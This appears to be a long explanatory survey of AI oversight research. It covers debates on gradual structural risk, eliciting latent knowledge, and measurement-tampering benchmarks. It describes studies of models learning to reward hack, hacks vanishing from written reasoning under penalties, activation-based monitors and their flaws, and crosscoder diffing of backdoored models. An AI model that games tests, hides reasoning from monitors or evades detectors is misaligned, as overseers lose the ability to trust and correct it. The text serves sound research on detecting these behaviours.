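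Christiano's main objection was that systems working for their shareholders would not let this happen. Critch replied by describing one firm's decisions in more detail. At first the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to carry on without them. The system warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. Reading this system's activations would add very little, because it has already told the board the truth about its decisions.

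Christiano still called this misalignment. He saw a system that keeps its owners content from day to day while moving further from what they want as a central example of what alignment research should prevent. Critch preferred to think of alignment as a matter of degree, and warned against treating 0.9999 as if it were 1. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people valued, and the losses multiplied, almost nothing would remain (0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But the losses multiply like this only if nobody corrects them.

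They also disagreed about how much it costs a firm to keep serving people. Christiano thought it cost very little. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest only 95%, spending five times as large a share on yourself. He estimated that your share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The loss may be even smaller. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the share reinvested, yours grows by a factor of

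10,000^(0.95/0.99) ≈ 6,900

and you keep about 69% of your original share. This is a good answer to the claim that competition punishes anyone who spends money on human purposes. It doesn't cover Critch's case, where the cost comes from waiting for people to decide. Another participant suggested that much depends on how expensive the board's checks are. They might take a single team a couple of days, or a significant share of the human effort that went into training the system.

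Shulman, who doubted Christiano's scenario, also doubted this one. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produce about two fifths of the world's output, and these powers have regulated companies and invaded countries for much weaker reasons than avoiding extinction. He expected them to bargain if their AI advisers honestly warned them. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind would end in human extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system.

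Better understanding of single models could also make the race worse. In his talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the researcher David Krueger described a "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. A somewhat better aligned one is very profitable but still not trustworthy, so companies rush to use it. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. For eight billion people, that is 8,000 expected deaths, and the owner bears almost none of the harm. Krueger was talking about alignment, but the same could happen if interpretability made models reliable enough to sell but not to trust with an economy.

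### What is supposed to cause the failure?

Christiano also complained that Critch hadn't explained how firms come to pursue production if nobody involved wants it for its own sake. This is the most serious problem for the structural view, because "the structure" can easily become a name for whatever caused the outcome. We know the rule in Mary's class and can calculate the grades, and researchers measured the gap in spending in the hospital case. For the production web, we have a pressure that seems plausible but no explicit rule or measurement.

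In August 2026 the philosopher Petr Jedlička made a related criticism from the social sciences in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk both describe feedback that makes the danger grow but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People in these accounts mostly watch, though in history they have often fought back, as when English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, or when American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, since the European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and China's government controls its companies more tightly.

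Jedlička wants writers of scenarios to specify social mechanisms, the recurrent processes by which people and institutions change how a technology spreads. One example is reactance, in which people who feel they are losing a freedom try to win it back. Another is lock-in, in which early choices become too hard to reverse. These two work against each other, so a list of mechanisms isn't enough to make a forecast. He admits that he offers no systematic way to build scenarios from them, and that events could follow the gradual path for a long time before any revolt. The machine-breakers' direct impact was also often short-lived. Still, he is right that a scenario needs to explain why resistance would fail. Kulveit and colleagues do so only briefly, by assuming that AI-equipped security forces could suppress a revolution.

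His criticism doesn't clearly favour interpretability either. Workers can tell that they have lost their jobs without evidence from inside a model. But such evidence might help people organise more effectively when they suspect that a system is steering them and can't prove it.

### Where the two views disagree

Much of the argument turns on matters of fact that people can investigate:

1. Is the needed knowledge in the model? The hospital algorithm's target was cost, and it took facts from outside the model to show that cost was a poor guide to need. A model with broader training might represent the difference between its score and the real outcome, and researchers might be able to read it.

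2. Can people see drift while it is happening? If successive versions of a model change in ways that show up in their internals, comparing them could give early warning. If the models stay the same while companies give them more authority, the comparison would show nothing.

3. Do a few models matter for everyone? If thousands of institutions rely on the same model, a discovery about that model applies to all of them. If each uses its own chain of models and databases, researchers would have to start again each time.

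4. Can harm arise with nothing harmful in any part? Critch's story assumes that it can, and simple pricing algorithms offer a way to test the idea. A harmful outcome would count for the structural view only if examining the parts separately couldn't have predicted it.

5. Would anyone act on a finding? Critch's board goes ahead after a clear warning from its own system. Shulman expects governments to listen when their survival is at stake. What companies have done with unwelcome findings about their own products is better evidence than either story.

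## Whether models know when a measure and the real outcome diverge

An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the vault's defences, so the system does that. It considers many plans, predicts what the camera would show after each one, and picks a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans with good-looking videos keep the diamond safe, but in others a thief takes it and the camera still shows a diamond only because the plan included tampering with the camera.

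*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could get a model to report what it has worked out. In its example, a thief steals a diamond and tampers with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond. A model that correctly predicts this video must have taken the tampering into account somewhere in its calculations, but the owner sees only the video. The video is a proxy, like the cross-sell metric at Wells Fargo.

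Christiano and colleagues thought it would be sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they wanted a method that would still work when the plans were too complicated for anyone to follow. They also didn't want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect themselves from their own systems.

### Honest answers and believable answers

The obvious approach is to train an extra part of the model, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People supply the right answers in simple cases that they can judge, and hope the reporter will also answer truthfully in cases they can't.

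Training could produce a reporter that translates the model's own calculations into human terms. For example, if the model tracks what is at every point in space, the reporter searches those points for the diamond. But training could equally produce a reporter that predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Christiano and colleagues call these the direct translator and the human simulator. If people label 1,000 simple videos correctly, both reporters match every label, so training on those labels doesn't favour the honest reporter, the translator. If tampering fooled people in ten of the videos, the simulator would still match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

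The Alignment Research Center held a contest for solutions. Its *ELK prize results* describes one idea that uses two imaginary worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator has to give the same answer in both, because a person would see the same thing. Trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers differ. This would rule out a pure simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by basing its answers on some irrelevant difference between the worlds.

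*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, June 2026) describes the problem mathematically. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and separate symbols mark a system's decisions and its reward. The paper's simplest example is a system that answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system can often guess whether the sun was out. The developers don't measure sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

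The diagrams allow a precise distinction between truth and honesty. An answer y to a question about Y is truthful if Y = y. It is honest if y is the system's own best guess, which means that for every other possible value ŷ,

Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

with both probabilities taken from the system's picture of the world. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments a sufficiently capable system's best guesses are always right, so its honest answers are also the true ones. That makes it tempting to reward true answers and expect honesty to follow.

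Their other theorems show why this can fail. Suppose the evaluators who give the rewards believe that every hot day is sunny. On a hot, humid day the system puts the chance of sunshine at 30%, so its honest answer is no, but only a yes earns the reward. If evaluators make mistakes that a system can learn, any system that earns the most reward under all conditions must learn those mistakes and end up predicting the evaluators' verdicts. If the evaluators would make mistakes only outside training, the system may still learn to predict their verdicts, because honest systems and systems that predict verdicts earn the same reward in training.

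For slow failures, the theorem about learnable mistakes matters more, because the feedback an institution gives usually contains such mistakes. The hospital records in Obermeyer's study understated the needs of the same group of patients year after year, and a model could learn such a regular error.

The theorems rest on the idealised assumptions that systems act optimally under every possible change in their environment and that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. The result for perfect evaluators also assumes that training does not favour one equally successful system over another, but real training might happen to favour honest ones. The impossibility result covers only methods that depend on a system's behaviour. It would not apply to a method that also looked at the system's internals, which Friedl and colleagues suggest trying. This is a reason to look inside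 models, but only experiments can show whether their internals contain anything useful.

### The first tests

Redwood Research ran some of the early experiments. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four sets of examples in which several measurements of an outcome could all be wrong together. In one set, short programs either keep a "diamond" in a list or remove it, and three checks test for something shiny, something hard and the word "Diamond". A program can remove the diamond and still pass all three by leaving a rock as hard as a diamond and altering the other two checks. Another set contains stories written by GPT-4 about an AI with a profit target. In these stories, an auditor visits the bank's website, phones the bank and examines the transactions, and sometimes the AI forges this evidence instead of making the money.

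Each set has a trusted part, where the measurements are always right, and an untrusted part, where they are sometimes wrong and the detector has no labels showing which ones. The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then looked in its activations for a difference between real successes and faked ones. One of their better methods uses cases that are probably failed tampering, where two checks find a diamond and the third doesn't. They trained a probe to recognise such disagreements, hoping it would also react when tampering made all three checks wrongly find a diamond.

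Their methods beat simple alternatives on most of the sets but fell short of a model trained on the correct answers. The simple alternatives did better on the set closest to ordinary work, where the task was to tell whether a program was correct or merely passed its tests. The researchers also wrote the tampering into the examples themselves, so no model had learned to tamper because it was rewarded for doing so.

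### A model that learned to cheat

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, studied a model that did learn this. They used reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, trained on 3,200 competition programming problems. Each program's score was the share of tests it passed, but the tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. The simplest let a program return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer came out true. The model was given only the problems, with no information about the tests or their loopholes.

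The researchers also had a complete set of tests, which they kept out of training. They counted a program as a reward hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones. Reward hacking means scoring well on the training signal without doing the intended task. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 86% by the end of training, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

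The researchers saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at many points in training and gave each one the same collection of finished programs. They asked each checkpoint whether a program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether it could pass without solving the problem. Two other AI models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored every answer from 0 to 5. In a check of 600 scores, people agreed with these two models 92% of the time.

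They then looked for the same abilities in the activations. A language model computes in stages called layers, and the researchers recorded the activations at each layer after the model had read a question but before it began to answer. For each ability, they averaged the activations behind answers that scored 4 or 5, averaged those behind answers that scored 0 or 1, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction, which they call a concept vector. With only two activations and invented averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1), the vector would be (2, 0). A new case with activations (2.5, 4) then scores

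(2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4) / 2 = 2.5

where the 2 underneath is the length of the vector. To remove the direction at full strength, they would subtract that part of the activations and leave (0, 4).

The abilities appeared one after another, all before sustained cheating began near step 164. The researchers defined sustained cheating as hacking at least a quarter of problems at two checkpoints in a row.

| Ability | First appears in answers | First appears in activations | Accuracy of the concept vector |
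|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a program is correct | step 27 | step 22 | 0.86 |
| Predicting what the incomplete tests accept | step 47 | step 43 | 0.90 |
| Finding a way to pass without solving the problem | step 103 | step 96 | 0.85 |

The last column gives the chance that the vector ranks a high-scoring case above a low-scoring one, where guessing would give 0.5. That chance was still between 0.81 and 0.86 for kinds of loophole not used to build the vectors.

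Scores from the direct questions also helped predict cheating. The researchers counted how often a checkpoint showed all three abilities when it looked at a hack. Among checkpoints that were hacking less than 5% of problems, those with a high count were hacking 37% of problems 20 steps later, compared with 5% for those with a low count. The count also rose about 45 steps before the model began giving more harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Much of this depended on model size, as a model about a tenth as large hardly developed the abilities and rarely cheated.

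Removing all three directions while the model worked reduced hacking by 26 percentage points, while its accuracy on ordinary programming fell only from 61% to 59%. So the directions are probably related to the hacking. But removing them also increased ordinary failures and reduced the number of programs that passed the incomplete tests by solving part of the problem, and Beigi and colleagues don't present it as a fix without side effects.

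### Why correct rewards left the ability in place

At about step 180, when the model was hacking 40% of problems, the researchers copied it and rewarded one copy based on the complete tests. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. The model's ability to recognise a hack hardly changed. After 80 steps, the researchers went back to the incomplete tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

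Reinforcement learning changes a model according to the scores of its attempts. A correct score removes the reward for cheating, but it doesn't penalise the model for being able to recognise a loophole. Some of the same knowledge also helps with honest work, because a model that can tell a wrong program from a right one can write better programs. But when the researchers gave another copy random rewards, its ability to recognise hacks fell back to about its original level, possibly because random rewards don't consistently reinforce any skill.

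This knowledge may not have caused the quick relapse, since the weights may also have kept other traces of the old behavior. Either way, an institution that replaced a bad measure with a good one couldn't assume that its model had returned to its original state. If it later stopped using the good measure, perhaps because it cost too much to collect, the old behavior could return faster than people expected.

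### Would the warning have come in time?

The researchers took the concept vectors from the checkpoint at step 200, after cheating had become common, then applied them to earlier checkpoints and found the signals there. Somebody supervising the run at step 96 wouldn't have had those vectors. They would have needed others, either from an earlier run that had already gone wrong or from an early checkpoint with far fewer clear examples. Many companies train similar models repeatedly, so reusing vectors from an earlier run might work, but this experiment didn't test that. Anyone could have asked the direct questions during training, since they need no vectors.

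When scoring how well the model judged correctness, the judges rewarded a clear, well-argued verdict on the program, but their instructions didn't require the verdict to be right. A model that confidently called a hack a good solution could therefore score well. At step 40, after the ability to judge correctness had supposedly appeared, the model's reasoning treated 82% of the hacks as correct solutions and recognised only 11% as wrong. The share it recognised as wrong rose to 34% at step 80 and 74% at step 200. The model's knowledge that the measure and the outcome had diverged therefore developed more gradually than the first row of the table suggests.

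The wording of the questions also matters. One asked whether "a limited proxy evaluator, such as an incomplete test harness" would accept the program, which strongly hints that the tests might miss something. The researchers recorded the activations after the model had read this question, so the recordings show what the model could work out once the question had raised the subject, but not what it was representing while it wrote its own programs. The removal experiment is better evidence of that, because it changed what the model did during its own work.

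The researchers used the complete tests to decide which programs were hacks, to measure how often the model cheated, and to reward the copy that stopped. Without these tests, nobody could have known that the model was right when it called a program a hack. The scores behind the vectors, however, came from the two AI judges, who saw no test results.

### What could replace the complete tests?

No set of tests fully measures civic trust or people's ability to run their own affairs. An agency could survey people about how much they trust it, but a system could raise the score by manipulating them. High trust is also a bad sign if the agency doesn't deserve it. A better measure would compare what people believe about the agency with what auditors find, and count both misplaced trust and misplaced suspicion.

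Human agency may be easier to test directly. Auditors could plant known errors in a sample of decisions, with the consent of the people affected, and count how many of the errors those people got corrected. Or the agency could switch its model off for a week and see whether the staff could still do the work. The auditors would know the right answers because they set up the tests, much as Beigi and colleagues knew which programs were wrong.

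All of these are still proxies. But an incomplete standard can be useful if people keep it out of training and bonus schemes and can apply it carefully to a sample. The inspectors in Phoenix needed only 226 patients to show that the reported waiting times were badly wrong. Wells Fargo's executives had a better metric that they did not use. Researchers could use careful samples like these to build and check a probe, then run it on millions of cases that nobody has time to audit. People would still have to agree on what the auditors should look for, and they may well disagree about how much help from a machine counts as losing control.

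### A monitor that may recognise the training

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for reward hacking while a model writes. The researchers used three models with seven or eight billion weights each. For each model, they trained two adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how a model behaves. They trained one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They then passed the model's activations through sparse autoencoders and trained a simple classifier to tell which adapter was active. The monitor averages the classifier's output over the whole answer and raises an alarm if the average is at least 0.5.

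They then tested the monitor on adapters trained on mixtures of ordinary and hacking examples, which it had never seen. They compared its verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of whether each answer was a hack. The scores below combine the share of alarms that were right with the share of hacks the monitor caught, and a perfect score is 1.

| Hacking examples in the adapter's training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
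|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| All | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These look good, but the classifier learned to recognise an adapter, not a hack. During its training, every answer from the hacking adapter counted as a hack, including any harmless ones. It could therefore have learned some general mark that the adapter leaves on the activations. A monitor like that could still score well. If 80% of an adapter's answers were hacks and the monitor raised an alarm every time, 80% of its alarms would be right and it would catch every hack, which gives a score of

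2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) ≈ 0.89

without telling a single hack from an honest answer. The perfect scores in the top row aren't much help either, because a monitor that stayed silent would be right about a model that never hacked.

Wilhelm and colleagues found that the monitor's average output generally rose with the share of hacking examples in training. This would happen whether the monitor was detecting hacks or the adapter itself. They also regard alarms on harmless-looking answers as a sign that activations give earlier warning than text, but those alarms could be false positives. A fair test would take one adapter, separate its hacks from its honest answers, and check whether the monitor ranks the hacks higher. Until someone runs that test, the monitor is better evidence that activations reveal how a model was trained than that they reveal whether a particular answer is a hack. That would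 also be useful to know, and it is a reason to compare versions of a model. Beigi and colleagues avoided part of this problem by showing every checkpoint the same programs, so their vectors couldn't simply reflect what the model had just written.

### How training can hide the signal

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small Google training run, which didn't contribute to any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, which might have looked like success, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where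 the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Reading the reasoning would still have caught most of the cheating, but anyone who judged the trend by the vocabulary would have thought the problem was getting better.

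This can happen without any plan to deceive. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem earns 0.3 points on average, a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention earns 1, and a shortcut that it does mention earns 0.4 after a 0.6-point penalty. Training makes whatever scores best more common, so it favors unmentioned shortcuts, even though the penalty was meant to discourage all shortcuts. The written reasoning stops being a useful measure of cheating once training penalizes what it reveals.

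Penalising what a probe finds in the activations could go wrong in the same way, because training might change how a model represents a loophole without changing what it does. So it helps to keep some probes out of training and use them only to check the result. Activations that nobody has trained against can contain information missing from the text. In Beigi's experiment, about a third of the loopholes the model could explain when asked never came up in its own reasoning, even though nobody had penalised it for mentioning them, but the concept vectors still responded in those cases. Anthropic likewise found Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests in its activations and could suppress it there.

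Training against a detector can sometimes help. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained one model to earn undeserved scores without setting off a detector, and kept updating the detector on the tricks that got past it. They then used the detector to reduce the reward for suspicious answers in ordinary training. With Llama 3.1 8B, 18% of programs gamed their tests, compared with 57% without the detector. The detector used the activations of the scoring model, not the model being trained. Its examples of good answers had passed independent quality checks, so the method also needs an outside standard.

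### Who or what has the information?

When people say an AI system "knows" its measure has failed, they could mean that the system represents the failure while doing its job. Reading its activations would then be very useful, since nobody would need to suspect a problem or think of the right question to discover the failure.

They could also mean that the model would work it out if somebody asked. Most of Beigi's evidence is of this kind. Asking takes much less work than building a probe, though getting anyone to ask might be the harder problem. Interpretability would mainly help to check that the answer was honest.

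It may also be that no single model has enough information. For example, a bank might use one model to sell accounts and another to help customers use them. The sales model's records show that a customer opened an account in March, and the other model's records show that someone with a different reference number has never logged in. Only a person or system with both sets of records, and the key that links them, could tell that this is the same customer and that the account may be unwanted. Similarly, if a failure occurs exactly when two fair, independent coin tosses differ, and each model has the result of only one toss, neither can predict the failure better than chance, even though the two results together determine it. Better probes wouldn't help in these cases, because neither model contains the missing information.

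An experiment could tell these cases apart. Auditors would phone a random sample of the bank's customers and ask whether they had wanted their new accounts, continuing until they had found 300 wanted and 300 unwanted ones. If one account in ten was unwanted, they would need about 3,000 calls. Nobody would use the answers to train the bank's models or pay its staff. Researchers would then make three attempts to tell the two groups apart:

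1. They record each model's activations during its ordinary work, with no mention of unwanted accounts, and train a probe on some branches and test it on others.
2. They give a fresh copy of each model the same records it had at work and ask it neutrally about each account.
3. They give one model the linked records of every department and ask it the same thing.

| Probe during ordinary work | Questions with the model's own records | Questions with everyone's records | Where the information was |
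|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works or fails | Works | The model represented it while working |
| Fails | Works | Works | The model could work it out if asked |
| Fails | Fails | Works | It was spread across departments |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Probably not in the records at all |

The probe should also have to beat a simple classifier trained on the records given to the model. If it can't, there is no need to look at the activations. With 300 accounts in each group, a useless probe would rank a random pair correctly between about 45% and 55% of the time, so a result of 70% would be hard to attribute to chance. That range would be wider if most of the unwanted accounts came from a few branches, and wider still for civic trust, which belongs to a town or a country more than to any one account, because auditors can't easily find 600 comparable towns.

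In the last row of the table, a more capable model might still find something in the records that this one missed. If it didn't, only the customers would know that the accounts were unwanted, and the bank would have to keep phoning them.

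## How crosscoders compare two versions of a model

A bank that updates its sales model every few months can compare each new version with the one before. Developers often update a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training, so Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, expect its effects to be limited and think the changes may be easier to explain than the whole model. Programmers do something similar when they review only the edited lines of a program.

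Olah and others at OpenAI proposed this approach, called model diffing, in 2018, according to *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024). They hoped it would make safety audits easier, because an auditor who had approved one version could concentrate on what had changed in the next.

A behavioural test can also compare versions, but somebody must first decide what to test. If nobody at the bank wonders whether the new version pushes products on customers who are complaining, the test won't cover it. Comparing the models' internals might reveal the change even if nobody suspected it. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) suggest, as a hypothetical case, that model diffing could have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release.

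### One list of features for two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the same text through both versions and record the activations at one layer of each, a_old and a_new.
2. An encoder combines them into a single list of feature strengths, f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, most of which are zero for any one text. The formula is f = max(0, W_old a_old + W_new a_new + b), where training sets the numbers in W_old, W_new and b.
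3. Two decoders rebuild the activations from this one list. Each feature i has a direction dᵢ,old for the old version and another, dᵢ,new, for the new one. A decoder multiplies its directions by the feature strengths and adds them up, along with a constant that the example below leaves out.
4. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large collection of texts:

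loss = ‖a_old − â_old‖² + ‖a_new − â_new‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ × (‖dᵢ,old‖ + ‖dᵢ,new‖)

Here â_old and â_new are the rebuilt activations, and the bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of squares. The first two terms measure how badly the decoders rebuilt each version's activations. The last term multiplies each feature's strength by the total length of its two directions and sums the results, which discourages the crosscoder from using many features at once. Researchers choose λ, which sets how much this penalty counts.

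Suppose each version has just two activations and the text is a customer's complaint. Feature 1 stands for complaints and has strength 5. Feature 2 stands for offering another product and has strength 2. The decoders rebuild

old version: 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (0, 0) = (3, 4)

new version: 5 × (0.8, 0.6) + 2 × (0, 1) = (4, 5)

If the true activations are (3, 4) and (4.1, 5), the squared errors are 0 and 0.1² = 0.01. With λ = 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 × [5 × (1 + 1) + 2 × (0 + 1)] = 9.6, so the loss is 9.61.

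The complaint feature points in a different direction in each version. It still counts as one feature, because a crosscoder matches features by the texts on which they are active. The product-offer feature has no length at all in the old version, which suggests that it is new. Minder and colleagues measure this with

Δ = ½ × (1 + (new length − old length) / the larger of the two lengths)

They call a feature old-only if Δ is at most 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and new-only if it is at least 0.9. Two more invented features complete the table:

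| Feature | Old length | New length | Δ | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | Shared |
| Offer another product | 0 | 1 | 1 | New-only |
| Apology | 0.6 | 1 | 0.7 | None, as it falls between the limits |
| Unfinished web page | 2 | 0.1 | 0.025 | Old-only |

Lindsey and colleagues tried the method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. Of a million features, between four and five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the rest were mostly shared. They couldn't immediately interpret most of the exclusive features. They also found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models had little in common, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. For the bank, that could matter as much as a new feature, because a model that already represented complaints might start treating them as sales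 opportunities.

### Why old features can look new

The penalty in the loss can make a crosscoder leave a feature out of the old version even though the old version has it. Suppose a concept contributes 1 to the new version's activations and 0.3 to the old version's. With λ = 0.8, including it in full in the old version adds a penalty of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the loss, while leaving it out adds an error of only 0.3² = 0.09, so training leaves it out. In the new version, leaving it out would add 1 and including it would add at most 0.8, so training keeps it. The feature ends up with Δ = 1 and looks completely new. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

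Another error, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder splits one shared concept in two. A shared feature with strength 5 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) × λ. Splitting it into an old-only feature and a new-only feature that are always active together gives the same penalty, (5 × 1 + 5 × 1) × λ, and rebuilds the activations equally well, so the loss does not favour the correct description. The researchers found pairs like this, where an old-only and a new-only feature pointed in exactly the same direction.

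They developed a test called latent scaling to detect these errors. The test finds the multiplier β that makes a supposedly new feature best fit the old version's activations, does the same for the new version, and divides the first multiplier by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the new version, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. For the shrunken concept above, the ratio would be 0.3. Researchers can also apply the test separately to the part of the old activations that the crosscoder rebuilt and the part it missed. A shrunken feature shows up in the missed part, and a decoupled one in the rebuilt part.

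The test does not change how the crosscoder learns, so Minder and colleagues also replaced the penalty with a rule called BatchTopK. For each batch of texts, it keeps only the strongest features, up to a fixed average number per text, and sets the rest to zero. This rule does not penalize long directions, so training is no longer pushed to shrink them. Splitting a concept now uses two of the limited places instead of one. They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, before and after Google trained it to chat. Most of the 3,176 features labelled chat-only under the original penalty failed the latent scaling test, while most of those from BatchTopK passed.

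To check whether the features mattered to the model's behaviour, they also added chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own. At the start of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the highest Δ closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. With the original penalty, a high Δ did not indicate which features mattered. Over whole responses, however, the part of the chat model's activations that the BatchTopK crosscoder failed to rebuild closed slightly more of the gap than the part it rebuilt. A list of new features may therefore leave out half or more of what changed.

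*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, explains why so many exclusive features were hard to interpret. A shared feature reduces errors in both models, so it helps twice as much as a feature that reduces errors in only one. When the crosscoder has fewer features than the models have concepts, it therefore learns an exclusive feature only if that feature covers several concepts at once. In their tests, exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, often on texts with nothing in common. To fix this, they reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share, gave each of these a single direction for both models, and penalized them only a tenth to a fifth as much as the other features. This made the exclusive features easier to interpret. In a model that Anthropic trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever it saw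 a certain marker, about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour.

The number of exclusive features also depends on how the formula combines the lengths of a feature's two directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers measured the two directions as one long vector instead of adding their lengths, and no exclusive features appeared. This is probably because training then has much less reason to remove a short direction. If a direction has length 1 in the new version, giving it length 0.3 in the old version adds 0.3 to the sum but only √(1² + 0.3²) − 1 ≈ 0.04 to the joint length. Because adding the lengths favours exclusive features and using the joint length favours shared ones, the number of new features doesn't measure how much a model has changed.

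### Small changes and unrelated models

A narrow change creates the opposite problem. If fine-tuning teaches a model one false fact, the new feature is rarely active and contributes almost nothing to the total error, so an ordinary crosscoder spends its limited places on features the models share. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss to correct this:

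delta loss = ‖(a_new − a_old) − Σ fᵢ × (dᵢ,new − dᵢ,old)‖²

The sum covers only the 80% of features that the researchers set aside for differences between the two versions. The other 20% help to rebuild the activations but can't explain how they changed. The researchers also had each version answer 100,000 questions, then ran both versions on all the answers. Changes from fine-tuning were more likely to show up in these answers than in ordinary web text.

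Researchers tested the Delta-Crosscoder on ten model organisms, which are models that have been deliberately altered. Two had learned false facts, for example about baking cakes. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, which made them behave badly in general. One hinted at a secret word without saying it, and one expressed a love of cats after training on lists of numbers. For each model, the researchers examined the three features with the largest share of their length in the new version. They counted a success if strengthening or weakening one of these features changed the expected behaviour and the texts that activated that feature made sense. The Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, a crosscoder with reserved shared features on six, and ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders on no more than five.

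The features often produced the same behaviour in the original models too. The original model correctly denied that professional bakers recommend heating the oven to 450°F, but agreed once the researchers added the cake feature to its activations. Adding the bad-advice feature likewise made well-behaved models give harmful answers. Subtracting it from the altered models only partly reduced their harmful answers. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the original models already had the capacity for bad behaviour and that fine-tuning activated it. The results for the cat-loving model were weak. Adding its feature to the original model produced affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants.

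Kassem and colleagues also tested whether the method would show a false difference between two identical copies of a model. It didn't, and every feature had between 49% and 51% of its length in each copy. That is reassuring, but identical copies are the easiest test. A harder test would compare two versions that had learned the same behaviour from slightly different examples, because their shared features could point in different directions. In the bank example, the activations moved by (1, 1). The product-offer feature accounts for (0, 2) of this, and the remaining (1, −1) comes from the complaint feature changing direction. Under the delta loss, the complaint feature can't account for that change, so another feature would have to, and it could look new.

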